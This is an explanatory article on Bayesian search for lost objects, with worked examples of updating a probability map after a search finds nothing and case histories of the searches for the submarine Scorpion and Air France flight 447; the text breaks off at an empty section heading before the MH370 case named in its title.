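# Bayesian search for lost objects: the Scorpion, Air France 447, MH370 and the meaning of a search that finds nothing

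## How does a search that finds nothing change the map?

Bayesian search is a method of looking for a lost object with limited resources. The searchers divide the area into cells, give each cell a probability of containing the object, and search the most promising cells first. If they find nothing, they lower the probability of the cells they searched, raise the probability of the others, and use the new figures to plan the next search. The method is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Coast guards use it to look for people adrift at sea, but it is best known from deep-water searches for wrecks, including those for the US Navy submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968; Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009; and Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which vanished in 2014 and is still missing.

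A search that ends without detecting its object has a null result. Most sweeps of a large area end that way, so much of the method is about what searchers can infer from a null result. In *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, a set of slides on the Air France case, the search analyst Colleen Keller (2015) wrote, "Negative information is still good information". How informative a null result is depends on how well the searchers looked and on what else might explain their failure. It is harder to interpret when nobody is sure that there is anything to find. Inspectors would face that problem if they had to look for undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that a party to an agreement had to report but did not.

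The theory dates from the Second World War. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, under Philip Morse, had worked out many of the basic concepts by the spring of 1942. Bernard Koopman, after whom the theory is usually named, joined Morse in 1943, according to INFORMS's biography *Bernard O. Koopman*. The Navy issued his *Search and Screening* as a confidential report in 1946. He later reworked the material into three papers for *Operations Research*, two in 1956 and a third, Koopman (1957), on how to distribute search effort over an area. Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) then made the theory rigorous. Stone also worked on the analyses for the Scorpion and Air France 447 searches.

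### Drawing the prior map

The prior map is the set of probabilities that planners assign to each possible location before a given search. Suppose an aircraft has gone down at sea and the planners have marked out three cells of seabed. They give cell A a probability of 0.4, cell B 0.3 and cell C 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is the outside probability, the probability that the aircraft lies somewhere the map does not cover.

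The probabilities on a search map seldom come from a single body of evidence. Reports about a loss tend to contradict each other, and averaging them produces nonsense. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual remedy. Analysts sort the information into scenarios, each a self-consistent account of how the object was lost. They draw a separate map for each scenario, usually by simulation, and weight each scenario by its credibility. The prior map is the weighted average of these maps. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) had already described a map built this way, from nine scenarios whose weights other people supplied.

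The map of A, B and C could have come from combining two scenarios. In the first, with weight 0.6, the aircraft kept to its course, and the probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for anywhere else. In the second, with weight 0.4, it turned back, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25 in the same order. Each probability on the map is the weighted sum of the two scenarios' values, so A gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

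### How well would the search have seen it?

Detection probability is the chance that a search would find the object if it were in the place searched. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a simplified guide for rescue planners, gives the example of an aircraft looking for an eight-person life raft. If the aircraft flies at 500 feet in clear daylight, on parallel tracks three nautical miles apart, its detection probability might be 75%. This figure assumes the raft is in the area, so the planner multiplies it by the probability that the raft is there to get the chance of finding it. If the probability that the object is in cell A is 0.4, a search of that cell with a detection probability of 0.8 has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of success.

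The detection probability, 0.8 here, is often the weakest part of the calculation. Ideally it comes from trials that measure a sensor's sweep width, which is roughly the width of the strip it effectively covers on one straight pass. A planner can then calculate the detection probability from the sweep width, the length of track and the size of the area. Rescue teams on land have often just asked the searchers. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) quote the standard question in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review for the Coast Guard: how many of ten clues in the area would the searcher have found? An answer of five becomes a detection probability of 50%. The reviewers object, reasonably, that searchers cannot report what they missed. Stone and colleagues concede that sensor estimates at sea are often a matter of judgment too, because nobody has tested the equipment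 against the object in question.

### Updating on a null result

After a null result, only one thing can be true of a searched cell if the object is in it, namely that the searchers missed it. The probability that the object was there and they missed it is the cell's prior probability multiplied by one minus the detection probability. Bayes' rule applies that multiplication to every location and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If p(j) is the prior probability of location j and d(j) the detection probability there, then

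new p(j) = p(j) × (1 − d(j)) / sum over all locations k of p(k) × (1 − d(k)).

Where nobody looked, d(j) is zero and the multiplication changes nothing.

Suppose the searchers cover cell A with a detection probability of 0.8 and find nothing. They multiply A's 0.4 by 0.2, the chance of missing the object if it is there, which gives 0.08. B, C and the outside keep 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four figures now add up to 0.68, so the searchers divide each by 0.68 to get the updated probabilities, called the posterior map. A falls to 0.12, while B rises to 0.44, C to 0.29 and the outside to 0.15, even though the searchers looked only in A. They then search B equally well, then C, and find nothing in either.

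| | Prior map | After A | After A and B | After A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Cell B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Cell C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Outside | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Cumulative detection probability | 0 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Cell A's probability drops sharply when the searchers cover it, then rises again with each failed search elsewhere. By the end, A is again the most likely of the three cells, but the object is more likely to be outside all three than in A.

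The empty search also changes the probabilities of the scenarios. A search of A had a 0.48 chance of finding the aircraft if it kept to its course, but only a 0.08 chance if it turned back. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of the steady course from 0.6 to 0.46 and raises that of the turn-back from 0.4 to 0.54, making the turn-back the more likely scenario.

Real analyses apply the same formula to particles instead of a few cells. A particle is one simulated location, or one simulated path if the object drifts, and has a share of the total probability. For each particle, Stone and colleagues computed the chance that the search would have detected an object there, reduced the particle's share accordingly and rescaled the shares. Tens of thousands of particles can represent a map of any shape, and the arithmetic is no harder than it was for A, B and C.

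### Cumulative detection probability and the world outside the map

The last row of the table gives the cumulative detection probability, which is the chance, judged from the prior map, that all the searching so far would have found the object. (Coast Guard manuals call this the cumulative probability of success, and keep "cumulative probability of detection" for repeated searches of a single area.) Searching A contributed 0.32 and searching B another 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which makes 0.56. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.44, the total before rescaling, which the planners had to divide by after searching B.

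Nobody searches outside the map, so a null result never lowers the probability that the object is there. After any run of null results, that probability equals its starting value divided by one minus the cumulative detection probability. After A and B, it is 0.1 / 0.44, or 0.23. A planner who started with only 0.01 outside the map, and whose searches reached a cumulative detection probability of 0.95, would now have to raise it to 0.2.

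But a starting value of zero stays at zero. Suppose the planners had assigned no probability to the area outside the cells and had spread all of it over A, B and C in the same proportions, 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Searching each cell once with a detection probability of 0.8 divides every figure by five, and rescaling multiplies it by five, so the map doesn't change. The searchers have covered every cell and found nothing, but the calculation gives them no way to conclude that the map was wrong. To prevent this, *Search Probability Theory*, a set of training slides for mountain rescuers, requires each planner to include a "Rest of the World" segment when distributing 100% over the search segments. Assigning zero needs a justification as strong as the one the Air France analysts had when they ruled out everywhere beyond the distance the aircraft could have flown after its last position report.

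Cooper and colleagues have a related worry about the rescaling itself. In their example, two segments of a search area together hold 0.9 of the probability and a third holds 0.1. Searchers cover the first two with a detection probability of 0.9 and find nothing. Before rescaling, 0.09 is left in the searched segments and 0.10 in the other. After rescaling, the figures are 0.47 and 0.53, which look like an ordinary, nearly even split. They think the unscaled numbers are more useful, because a planner can see from them that the search had an 81% chance of success and that perhaps the true scenario is one nobody has thought of. A tired planner may well miss this in the rescaled figures, but no information is lost if the planner keeps the total, 0.19, next to the rescaled map.

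Leaving out the rescaling leads to a worse mistake. The Coast Guard's guide does not rescale, and it concludes that once the cumulative figure reaches 99%, further searching can have at most a 1% chance of success. That is correct as a forecast made before the first sweep, but wrong once searchers know that the sweeps failed. In the example, the sweeps of A and B found nothing, and the cumulative detection probability is 0.56. Of the probability inside the map, 0.34 is left, so by the guide's reasoning further searching could succeed at most 34% of the time. But given the two failures, the chance that the aircraft is still somewhere in the three cells is 0.34 / 0.44, or 77%. Searchers should stop because the outside probability has grown too large or the remaining chance is not worth the cost, and a high cumulative detection probability does not establish either.

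### Where to search next

Updating the map is half of the method. The other half is deciding where to spend limited effort, and Stone and colleagues state this as the optimal search problem. The object is in one of J cells, with probability p(j) for cell j. Each cell has a detection function b_j(z), the probability of detecting the object with z hours of effort if it is in that cell. A plan Z assigns z_j hours to each cell. Its probability of detection and its cost are

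P(Z) = sum over j of b_j(z_j) × p(j), and C(Z) = sum over j of z_j.

With T hours available, the problem is to find the plan Z that maximizes P(Z) while keeping C(Z) at or below T.

The answer depends on the shape of the detection function. Koopman used an exponential one, b(z) = 1 − exp(−Kz), where K measures how fast the sensor works. Its important property is diminishing returns. The first hour in a cell does more than the second, so the best place for the next hour is wherever probability times the current rate of return is highest. In the example, let one day's work in a single cell give a detection probability of 0.8, and let the searchers have two days. The obvious plan is a day in A and a day in B, with a 0.56 chance of success. The optimal plan starts in A and stays for less than a fifth of a day, until A has fallen to the level of B. It then divides the effort between A and B until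 both have fallen to the level of C, and after that it divides the effort equally among all three. A gets 0.87 of a day, B 0.69 and C 0.44, and the chance of success rises to 0.60. (The outside gets nothing, since nobody has a plan for searching it.)

This gradual spreading is typical. For a map shaped like a bell curve around one point, Richardson shows that the optimal plan covers a disk that grows as more effort becomes available, searching the middle repeatedly. A searcher who returns to a cell already searched may therefore be following the optimal plan. With an exponential detection function, two quick sweeps of an area find as much as one careful sweep with the same total effort, and with better detection functions the careful sweep can find more. Cooper and colleagues trace a contrary belief, common in land rescue manuals since the 1970s, that the two quick sweeps find more.

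### When two passes are really one

The exponential function assumes that repeated searches of the same area fail independently, so the chances of missing the object can be multiplied. Two days in cell A, each with a detection probability of 0.8, give 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The Coast Guard's guide does the same with an area searched twice, at 0.6 and then at 0.7. The chance of missing the object both times is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the two searches together reach 0.88. The assumption is reasonable when a wave hides a raft just as the aircraft flies over, because that wave won't affect the next pass. But if searchers miss a raft because it is the color of the sea, it will be as hard to spot tomorrow, so the two searches are not independent.

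A shared failure is a single cause that makes every pass fail. Suppose the searchers of cells A, B and C are listening for a locator beacon, a device on the flight recorder that sends out sound pulses under water. The beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and a ship passing over a cell will always hear a working beacon in it. A single pass then has a detection probability of 0.8, as before, and one pass over each cell gives the same posterior map as in the table.

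The ships then make a second pass and again hear nothing. An analyst who treats the passes as independent divides the probabilities of the three cells by five again. That calculation raises the cumulative detection probability from 0.72 to 0.86 and the outside probability from 0.36 to 0.74. But a dead beacon would still be dead on the second pass, and a working one in those cells would have been heard on the first. The second pass therefore adds no evidence, and the outside probability should stay at 0.36. The silence on the first pass had already raised the probability of a dead beacon from 0.2 to 0.71.

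An analyst who assumes independence will give up on the map and look elsewhere, while one who allows for a dead beacon will search A, B and C again with an instrument that does not need a beacon. Side-scan sonar, which makes images of the seabed from sound echoes, is one such instrument.

In practice, failures are often partly shared, and analysts have to guess how much. For the two beacons on Air France 447, Stone and colleagues calculated a detection probability of 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. A cleaner treatment gives each location on the map two probabilities, one for a working beacon and one for a dead one, and uses the null result to update them all at once. Stone (2017), in the slides *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, listed this among the things the Air France analysis should have done. The theory was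 already available in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (Richardson and Belkin, 1972), which treated a sensor whose capability is "fixed but not known in advance" and derived how an unsuccessful search should change the probabilities for both the sensor's capability and the object's location.

### Whose probabilities are these?

The probability of 0.4 in cell A measures the analysts' best understanding of the evidence, and in that sense it is subjective. It can't be a long-run frequency, like the share of heads in many coin tosses, because a crash happens only once. As Stone and colleagues put it, nobody can recreate the conditions 1,000 times and record where the aircraft hits the water. Parts of the 0.4 may rest on hard data, such as the record of earlier accidents, but other parts, especially the scenario weights, are judgment. Stone defends this on practical grounds, since searchers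 usually have to act before more data can settle the question.

Analysts can disagree about the prior map, which is subjective, and about the detection probability, but once they have chosen both, the rules of probability determine the update. If two analysts with different prior maps both accept a detection probability of 0.8 for the search of A, both must cut the odds of A against C by a factor of five when that search finds nothing.

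Still, the subjective detection probability can be far from the true one in a particular case, a difference Hong (2026) examines in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. The subjective probability is an average over the map, while the true one depends only on the effort spent where the object really is. After the searches of A and B, the subjective probability is 0.56, but the true one is 0.8 if the aircraft lies in A or B and zero if it lies in C or outside. Hong shows that a plan that is optimal by the map can have a lower true detection probability than some other plan. Similarly, when planners blend conflicting scenarios into one map, as they normally do, the resulting plan may do worse than dividing the effort among the plans that each scenario recommends. Planners can't tell in advance when this will happen, because it depends on where the object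 is. For the same reason, they can't maximize the true detection probability, which would require putting all the effort on the object's actual location.

Hong also proves that if the searchers keep following the optimal plan and their effort grows without limit, the true detection probability approaches 1 even when the map is badly wrong. The proof requires that the map give some probability to the place where the object lies, and that enough effort there make detection practically certain. An aircraft outside A, B and C violates the first condition, and a dead beacon violates the second.

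## Did the probability map find the submarine Scorpion?

When the US Navy searched for its submarine Scorpion in 1968, the prior map was close to right. Richardson and Stone reported that the wreck lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior probability, but the search ship still took almost five months to find it. Naval records and later work on the sound recordings suggest that most of the credit does not belong to the map or to John Craven, chief scientist of the Navy's Special Projects Office, although popular accounts treat the search as a triumph for both.

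### The hydrogen bomb off Palomares

The Navy had tried the method two years earlier. In January 1966 a hydrogen bomb from a disabled American bomber fell into the Mediterranean near the Spanish village of Palomares. The Naval Research Laboratory sent Mizar, a converted cargo ship that towed cameras just above the seabed. *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA* (Brundage, 1988) reprints the laboratory's 1966 account. Mizar's team had orders to search an area near where a Spanish fisherman had reported the bomb's fall. They searched all of it and found nothing. They were about halfway through a second area when Alvin, a small crewed submersible, found the bomb a short distance to the southeast. The first attempt to raise it cut the lifting line, and Alvin had to find the bomb again before the Navy recovered it in April from a depth of 2,850 feet.

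The Scorpion analysts took their measures of search effectiveness from Palomares. Richardson and Stone report that the search there had already used them, and Brundage dates their introduction to that operation. It is less clear how far a map guided the Palomares searchers. In the National Interest's *Nuclear Lost and Found*, a typical popular account, the bomb lay in a high-probability area of Craven's latest map, but the fisherman had already led a minesweeper to the spot, and its sonar had picked up a promising signal. His eyewitness report and the sonar contact would probably have brought Alvin there without any map.

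### How sound recordings narrowed the search

Scorpion, with 99 men on board, was returning to Norfolk, Virginia, after three months in the Mediterranean. Late on May 21, 1968, it sent its last message, giving its position, a course of 290 degrees (a little north of west) and a planned speed of 18 knots. It had almost 2,500 nautical miles to go. The Navy announced that the submarine was missing when it failed to arrive on May 27. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, who commanded the Atlantic submarine fleet, had started a secret search on May 24, after Scorpion failed to answer several messages. By May 28 he and others believed that an explosion had destroyed it, because hydrophones (underwater microphones) had picked up the sounds.

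Some of the hydrophones belonged to the Navy's secret listening network and others to civilian research stations, including one in Bermuda run by Gordon Hamilton. *The Scorpion gets Stung* (Hallett, 2013) collects the memories of Miles Mayall, who worked there. Hamilton called him back one evening, and they found the sounds in their records overnight and got arrival times from the Canary Islands by radio. It took about a week to establish a firm position.

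Analysts locate a sound by comparing its arrival times at different stations. The difference in arrival times between two stations places the source somewhere along a curve on the chart. A third station gives a second curve, and the source is where the two cross. In *Why the USS SCORPION (SSN 589) Was Lost 50 years Ago*, Rule (2018), who was the lead acoustic analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence for 42 years, says such a fix in the open ocean is accurate to one nautical mile at best.

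The recordings also showed that Scorpion was lost early in the evening of May 22. By then it should have been about 330 nautical miles along its track. Rule calculates that the wreck lies 297 miles from the last reported position, on the planned course and about 35 miles behind schedule. The Navy combined the sounds with the presumed track and speed to mark out an area of "special interest" some 400 miles southwest of the Azores. On May 31, nine days after the sinking, it sent the ship Compass Island to survey the area.

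One way to judge the value of the recordings is to estimate how long a camera search would have taken without them. Mizar's camera photographed a strip about 100 feet wide at one knot, so it needed two and a half days to cover one square nautical mile. The first two rows of the table assume the wreck lay within five nautical miles of the planned track.

| What the searchers know | Area (square nautical miles) | Time to photograph it once, without a break |
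|---|---|---|
| The planned track only | 24,700 | 170 years |
| The track and the time of the sounds, to within 35 miles | 700 | 5 years |
| An acoustic fix good to 3 miles | 28 | 10 weeks |
| An acoustic fix good to 1 mile | 3 | 8 days |

Sonar covers ground faster than a camera, so a real search would take less time, but the rows would keep roughly the same proportions. In 1968 the searchers probably either had a fix much less accurate than one mile or did not trust the one they had. Mizar photographed 12 square miles of seabed, nearly four times the area of a circle with a one-mile radius.

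### Nine scenarios and a running score

The searchers had to decide where to lower the camera within the area of special interest. Richardson and Stone started from nine scenarios for the loss, each with a credibility weight, which they describe as "postulated by others". The analysts turned these into a prior map by Monte Carlo simulation, playing out the loss many times with random values for the uncertain quantities. Each run picks a scenario with probability equal to its weight. It might then draw a position for the first explosion from the range of error in the acoustic fix, draw a distance and direction for the sinking hull, and mark the cell where the hull lands. After thousands of runs, the share of hulls in each cell is that cell's prior probability.

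On board, the analysts computed what they called a local effectiveness probability, or LEP, for each cell. This is the detection probability for the cell, counting all the searching there so far. A cell that nobody has visited has an LEP of zero, and every pass with a working instrument raises it. They multiplied each LEP by the cell's prior probability and added up the results:

SEP = sum over all cells j of p(j) × LEP(j).

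Search effectiveness probability (SEP) is another name for the cumulative detection probability. The analysts also repeatedly recalculated the posterior map from the LEPs during the search and used it to recommend where to search next.

An LEP records where the instruments went and how well they worked, and it does not depend on the scenarios. If someone had thought of a tenth scenario in August, the analysts could have drawn a new prior map and applied the LEPs they already had, without losing any of the summer's work. But an LEP's accuracy depends on the ship's navigation. Mizar's camera hung from a cable up to 20,000 feet long. The crew tracked it by sound relative to the ship, took the ship's position from satellites, and laid transponders on the seabed when they wanted to search an area systematically. If the camera was a few hundred yards from where the crew thought it was, the analysts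 would give a high LEP to a cell that had not been properly searched, and the posterior map would then lead them to search elsewhere.

### Five months and a piece of bent metal

Mizar left Norfolk on June 2. The Navy declared Scorpion and its crew presumed lost on June 5 and struck the submarine from its list on June 30, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion (SSN-589)*. But the search continued, and the scientific party changed once a month in the Azores. The party normally consisted of twelve people from the laboratory, four satellite navigators and one operations analyst from Wagner Associates, a consulting firm.

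Mizar towed an aluminum frame about 30 feet above the seabed. The frame carried a side-scan sonar, a wide-angle camera with enough film for 35 hours, and a magnetometer, which detects iron and steel. The crew had to haul up the frame and develop the film before anyone could see the photographs. Between June and November the ship covered 2,600 miles at search speed and took 119,000 photographs. The main debris field, by Rule's account, measured about 800 by 400 feet, roughly a thousandth of the area photographed.

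Early in the search, one photograph showed a bent piece of sheet metal. The magnetometer had picked up a signal in the same area like that of a man-made object, but the team attributed it to magnetic rock. They found no other magnetic signals there and could not prove that the metal came from Scorpion, so they moved on to other areas. In October, after months without success, they decided to go back. Within a few days, on October 28, the magnetometer gave the right kind of signal, the sonar showed an object standing clear of the bottom, and the film showed a large section of the hull. On the next run the tow cable broke and the instrument frame fell 10,000 feet to the seabed, but the crew had a spare.

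Brundage thinks the searchers undervalued the metal and that "five months were wasted". He belonged to the laboratory's search team and was writing twenty years later, when everyone knew where the wreck was. In June the metal could have been rubbish from a passing ship. Still, he identifies a weakness in the method. An LEP records failures to find the object. It doesn't account for a clue that might or might not come from the object, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

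The analysts can use Bayes' rule to include the clue if they are willing to estimate how strong it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that they give the neighborhood of the metal a probability of 0.05 and judge that a camera is ten times as likely to photograph such a piece near the wreck as on an ordinary patch of seabed. The odds rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 0.34. With a ratio of two, the probability rises only to about 0.1. The decision depends on that ratio, and nobody had figures for how often scrap metal turns up at 11,000 feet. If the analysts gave the metal too little weight, every empty pass nearby would raise the LEPs around it, and they would follow the calculation and send the ship away from its best clue.

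Eighteen years later, Richardson still listed searches with false targets among the unsolved problems of search theory. He also asked for systematic ways to build a prior map from conflicting opinions.

The map's peak was only 260 yards from the wreck, which makes the delay harder to excuse. If the map was ready by June, the searchers had two reasons to stay in the area, and they left anyway. But 260 yards is about eight times the width of the strip the camera photographed, so the team could have photographed all of the most probable cell and still missed the hull.

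### Craven and the bets

The best-known version of the story comes from *Blind Man's Bluff*, a 1998 book about American submarine espionage by Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew. In it, Craven asks experts to bet on competing scenarios for the loss and turns their bets into a probability map, and searchers find the wreck close to the location predicted by the map. The story is now a standard way to explain Bayesian search. Davies (2016), in *Geek of the week*, recommends it for that purpose but notes that people dispute the details.

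Part of the popular version fits the technical account. Somebody supplied Richardson and Stone with nine weighted scenarios, and Craven was presumably among the "others" they mention. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the experts placed actual bets. But the popular version leaves out the analysts who kept track of the search at sea, and it makes the find look like a direct result of the map. According to the laboratory, Mizar found the hull after going back to the bent metal.

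Craven's explanation of the loss has also fared badly. He believed that one of Scorpion's torpedoes had started running on board, and that the captain had turned the submarine around to disarm it. His evidence was the timing of sounds recorded at two stations, one east of the wreck and one west. If the submarine moved east between two sounds, the second would have a shorter trip to the eastern station and a longer trip to the western one. Sound travels roughly 4,900 feet per second in seawater, so 4,900 feet of eastward movement would change the difference between the two arrival times by two seconds. Craven estimated a change of two seconds over 111.6 seconds, which means Scorpion would have been moving east at 26 knots when it should have been heading west.

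Dan McMillin, an engineer who had helped develop the Navy's listening network, measured the same signals more precisely. He found a change of 0.04 seconds, equivalent to about 100 feet, or half a knot. According to Rule, McMillin noted on his worksheet that he telephoned Craven with this result on July 18, 1968, more than three months before the wreck was found. Rule later confirmed the timings from a tape of the signals. *Why the Scorpion Propeller and Shaft Separated from the Hull* describes the tape, which came from a single hydrophone near La Palma, in the Canary Islands, 821 nautical miles away. Rule concludes that the sounds came from a wreck already sinking almost straight down, and that Scorpion could not have turned around and averaged 26 knots in under two minutes.

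Rule has taken a side in the dispute about why Scorpion sank. He argues for a battery explosion, as the Navy's Structural Analysis Group did in 1970, while the official court of inquiry twice failed to settle on a cause. The U.S. Naval Institute history describes Craven's torpedo theory and the objections to it without endorsing either. The timing evidence about the turn is strong, though. The wreck's position on the planned course adds little, because the turn would have moved the submarine less than one nautical mile.

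The mistake may have done the search little harm. If the scenarios all started from the acoustic fix, as the Navy's search area did, a false story about the submarine's last two minutes could shift the map by only a mile or so. The map's peak could then be close to the wreck even if the scenario behind it was wrong, so its position is poor evidence for Craven's account of the loss. One good result also cannot establish that the weights were sound.

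### The fix, the sensors and the map

The acoustic fix deserves most of the credit. Without it, the search would have taken years even if the searchers had known the time of the loss, and no weighting of scenarios could have replaced it. Hamilton's obituary in Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Gordon R. Hamilton ’44*, calls his help in locating the wreck his "crowning achievement". That seems fair, although he shared the work with the Navy's own analysts.

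All three towed instruments detected the hull in October, and a camera had produced the only useful clue before that. But the instruments were very slow, so a wrong decision in June wasted a lot of time.

The map's contribution to the find is the hardest to estimate. Stone and colleagues, who later applied the same approach to Air France 447, count Scorpion among its important successes. The map's peak was certainly well placed. But because the fix was accurate to three miles, even a perfect map could have saved at most about ten weeks of photography, whereas the fix itself saved years. The map may have helped in October by supporting the decision to go back. The analysts were recommending search areas from the posterior map, and every empty sweep elsewhere would have shifted probability back toward the area around the peak, as it did for cell A in the earlier example. However, the laboratory's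 account gives only the metal as the reason for going back.

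## Why did the first searches for Air France 447 miss the wreck?

The searchers for Air France flight 447 had nothing comparable to the acoustic fix that the Scorpion searchers started from. They took almost two years to find the wreck, which lay 6.5 nautical miles from the aircraft's last reported position. Three underwater searches failed before one succeeded. During the first, a ship towed a hydrophone within about two kilometers of the wreck, when the locator beacons on the flight recorders should still have been working.

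### A circle of 17,000 square kilometers

The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, disappeared early on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It was more than 500 nautical miles from the nearest coast, and no radar covered the area. According to *Sea Search Operations* (2012), a review by the French air accident investigators (the BEA), the only evidence of its position came from reports it sent automatically every ten minutes.

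The last position report came at about 2:10 UTC. The aircraft kept sending maintenance messages until 2:14:26, then missed one that was due within the next minute, so it could have flown for at most about five minutes after the last position report. At cruising speed, it would have covered 40 nautical miles in that time. A circle of that radius encloses more than 17,000 km². With a gap of one minute instead of five, the area would have been a twenty-fifth of the size. The BEA later recommended that aircraft start transmitting data as soon as an emergency begins.

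The circle lay over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. The water was about 3,000 meters deep on average, and about 27% of the seabed was steep, high ground.

### Six days of drift

For almost six days, aircraft and ships found no trace of the Airbus on the surface. Brazil's defense minister announced on June 2 that searchers had seen debris, and a helicopter picked up more objects on June 4, but all of it was other rubbish, which was plentiful in the area. A French radar plane recorded 363 echoes in one turn of its antenna, and its crew could not tell floating wreckage from whales or breaking waves without sending someone to look. On June 6, a Brazilian ship recovered a numbered seat, two bodies and a suitcase containing an Air France boarding card, about 38 nautical miles north of the aircraft's last known position. Searchers eventually collected more than 1,000 pieces of the aircraft and 50 bodies.

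The delay hurt the underwater search too. Oceanographers can trace floating debris back to the point of impact if they know the winds and currents, but each day of drift adds to the error. The first aircraft to arrive had dropped no buoys to measure the currents. In June 2009 several weather and naval services used ocean models to trace the debris back, and their results differed by about 100 km. The circle's radius was 74 km, so the calculations could not narrow the search.

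### Listening for the beacons

Each of the two flight recorders had a locator beacon designed to send out a short pulse at 37.5 kHz about once a second for at least 30 days. The pulses carry two to three kilometers, so in water this deep a ship has to lower its hydrophone toward the seabed. Two chartered tugs, the Fairmount Glacier and the Fairmount Expedition, towed US Navy hydrophones on about six kilometers of cable, following parallel lines some 2,600 meters apart at about three knots. An operator on a tug passing a working beacon would have had about half an hour to hear it, including five minutes when it was loudest.

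The French nuclear submarine Emeraude listened in other areas, and the research ship Pourquoi Pas? checked suspicious sounds. By July 10, after 31 days, they had covered about 22,000 km² without hearing a beacon. That area was 76% of the target zone, which extended beyond the circle in case the aircraft had turned back.

Presuming the beacons' batteries were dead, the searchers switched to side-scan sonar. Between July 27 and August 17, the *Pourquoi Pas?* towed a sonar over 1,230 km² south of the last known position without finding the wreck. The seabed there was fairly flat, and the hydrophones had not covered it.

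The August search also covered the site of an oil slick that a radar satellite had imaged on June 2. *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, by Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues, estimated that the slick might contain half a cubic meter of fuel. The aircraft had about 54 cubic meters left in its tanks, and the paper estimated that around 1% of a spill that size would remain after 30 hours, which is about the same amount. But the BEA later concluded from the wreck's position that the slick had nothing to do with the crash. In the Scorpion search, by contrast, the searchers gave too little weight to a piece of metal that did come from the wreck.

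### How the drift committee drew its rectangle

Towed sonar covered about 100 km² a day, so searching the rest of the circle would have taken more than five months. To shorten the search, the BEA asked oceanographers from France, Britain, Russia and the United States to improve the drift calculations. This drift committee, whose lead author was Michel Ollitrault of the French marine institute IFREMER, began by reconstructing the surface currents of early June 2009. It had the tracks of two scientific drifters and 17 fishing buoys, plus brief surface drifts from eight floats that spent most of their time at depth. The committee made some estimates by interpolating between these measurements and took others from numerical ocean models.

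The committee then chose six sightings of bodies and debris from June 5 to 7, including the first bodies and a galley. With each model, it traced all six back to the time of the crash, allowing for the wind, and averaged the six starting points. It also compared the models with the buoys to estimate how far off each model would be after five days.

In the last steps, according to Stone and colleagues, the committee dropped the results it considered outliers and gave each remaining estimate a bell-shaped error in two dimensions. It combined these estimates into a weighted average with its own error, then drew a rectangle around that average large enough to have a 95% probability of containing the wreck. The rectangle lay north and west of the last position. Ollitrault and colleagues put its area at 3,000 km², while *Recherches en mer AF 447*, a set of training slides from ICAO, the UN aviation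 agency, gives 2,000 km².

Two ships began searching the rectangle on April 2, 2010. One towed a sonar over the plains in the east, and the other launched three REMUS vehicles, battery-powered robots that carry their own sonar, over the rougher ground in the west. By April 25 they had covered about 4,500 km² without finding the aircraft. One of the ships continued into the surrounding areas in May and found nothing there either.

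### Why the 95% was wrong

The committee's members rechecked the sonar images that autumn and found the quality so high that they concluded their best estimates of the impact point were probably all wrong.

The problem was the first two days of drift. On June 1 and 2 the nearest buoy was at least 100 km from the last known position, so almost nothing constrained estimates of the currents there. Ollitrault and colleagues trusted the trajectories back to the start of June 3, where the interpolation and one of the better models agreed. The currents in the 46 hours before that were unknown. At a typical speed of 0.3 meters per second, debris could have drifted 50 km in that time, in any direction. Their slides label a circle of that radius around the June 3 position "A research zone that could have been proposed, but was not". It covers about 7,900 km², more than two and a half times the area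 of the rectangle.

The rectangle's small size might have been a warning. A rectangle of 3,000 km² holds 95% of a bell-shaped error only if the standard deviation is no more than about 12 km in each direction, a typical miss of about 17 km. The committee itself put the error after five days at about 25 km for the interpolation and 35 to 100 km for the models. Averaging several estimates can reduce the error that much if they are wrong in different directions. But these estimates all lacked data for the same two days and the same patch of sea, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. The three models that the committee rated best all pointed north-northwest, but because they shared these gaps, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

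The rectangle was also based on drift alone and took no account of where aircraft had come down in earlier accidents. In October 2009, Russian investigators had briefed the BEA's inquiry on nine accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude. Each aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began, which favored the middle of the circle. The middle may also have seemed a poor choice because crews on the tugs had already listened there.

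Stone and colleagues, of the consulting firm Metron, argue that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They have a point about the missing evidence, but Ollitrault reached much the same area without their methods. In November 2010, two months before the BEA published Metron's analysis, he treated the first two days' currents as largely unknown and suggested searching within 20 nautical miles of the last position, except where sonar had already covered. A more realistic error estimate might therefore have been enough to make searchers reconsider the middle of the circle.

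Better drift data would have helped more. In June 2010 the French Navy dropped nine buoys in the area, and eight worked. With buoys about 50 km apart, the committee could use interpolation to reproduce their drift to within about 10 km after five days. If the first search aircraft had dropped a similar set a year earlier, a rectangle of this size might have been justified. The BEA recommended that search aircraft carry such buoys.

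### The submarine's false alarm

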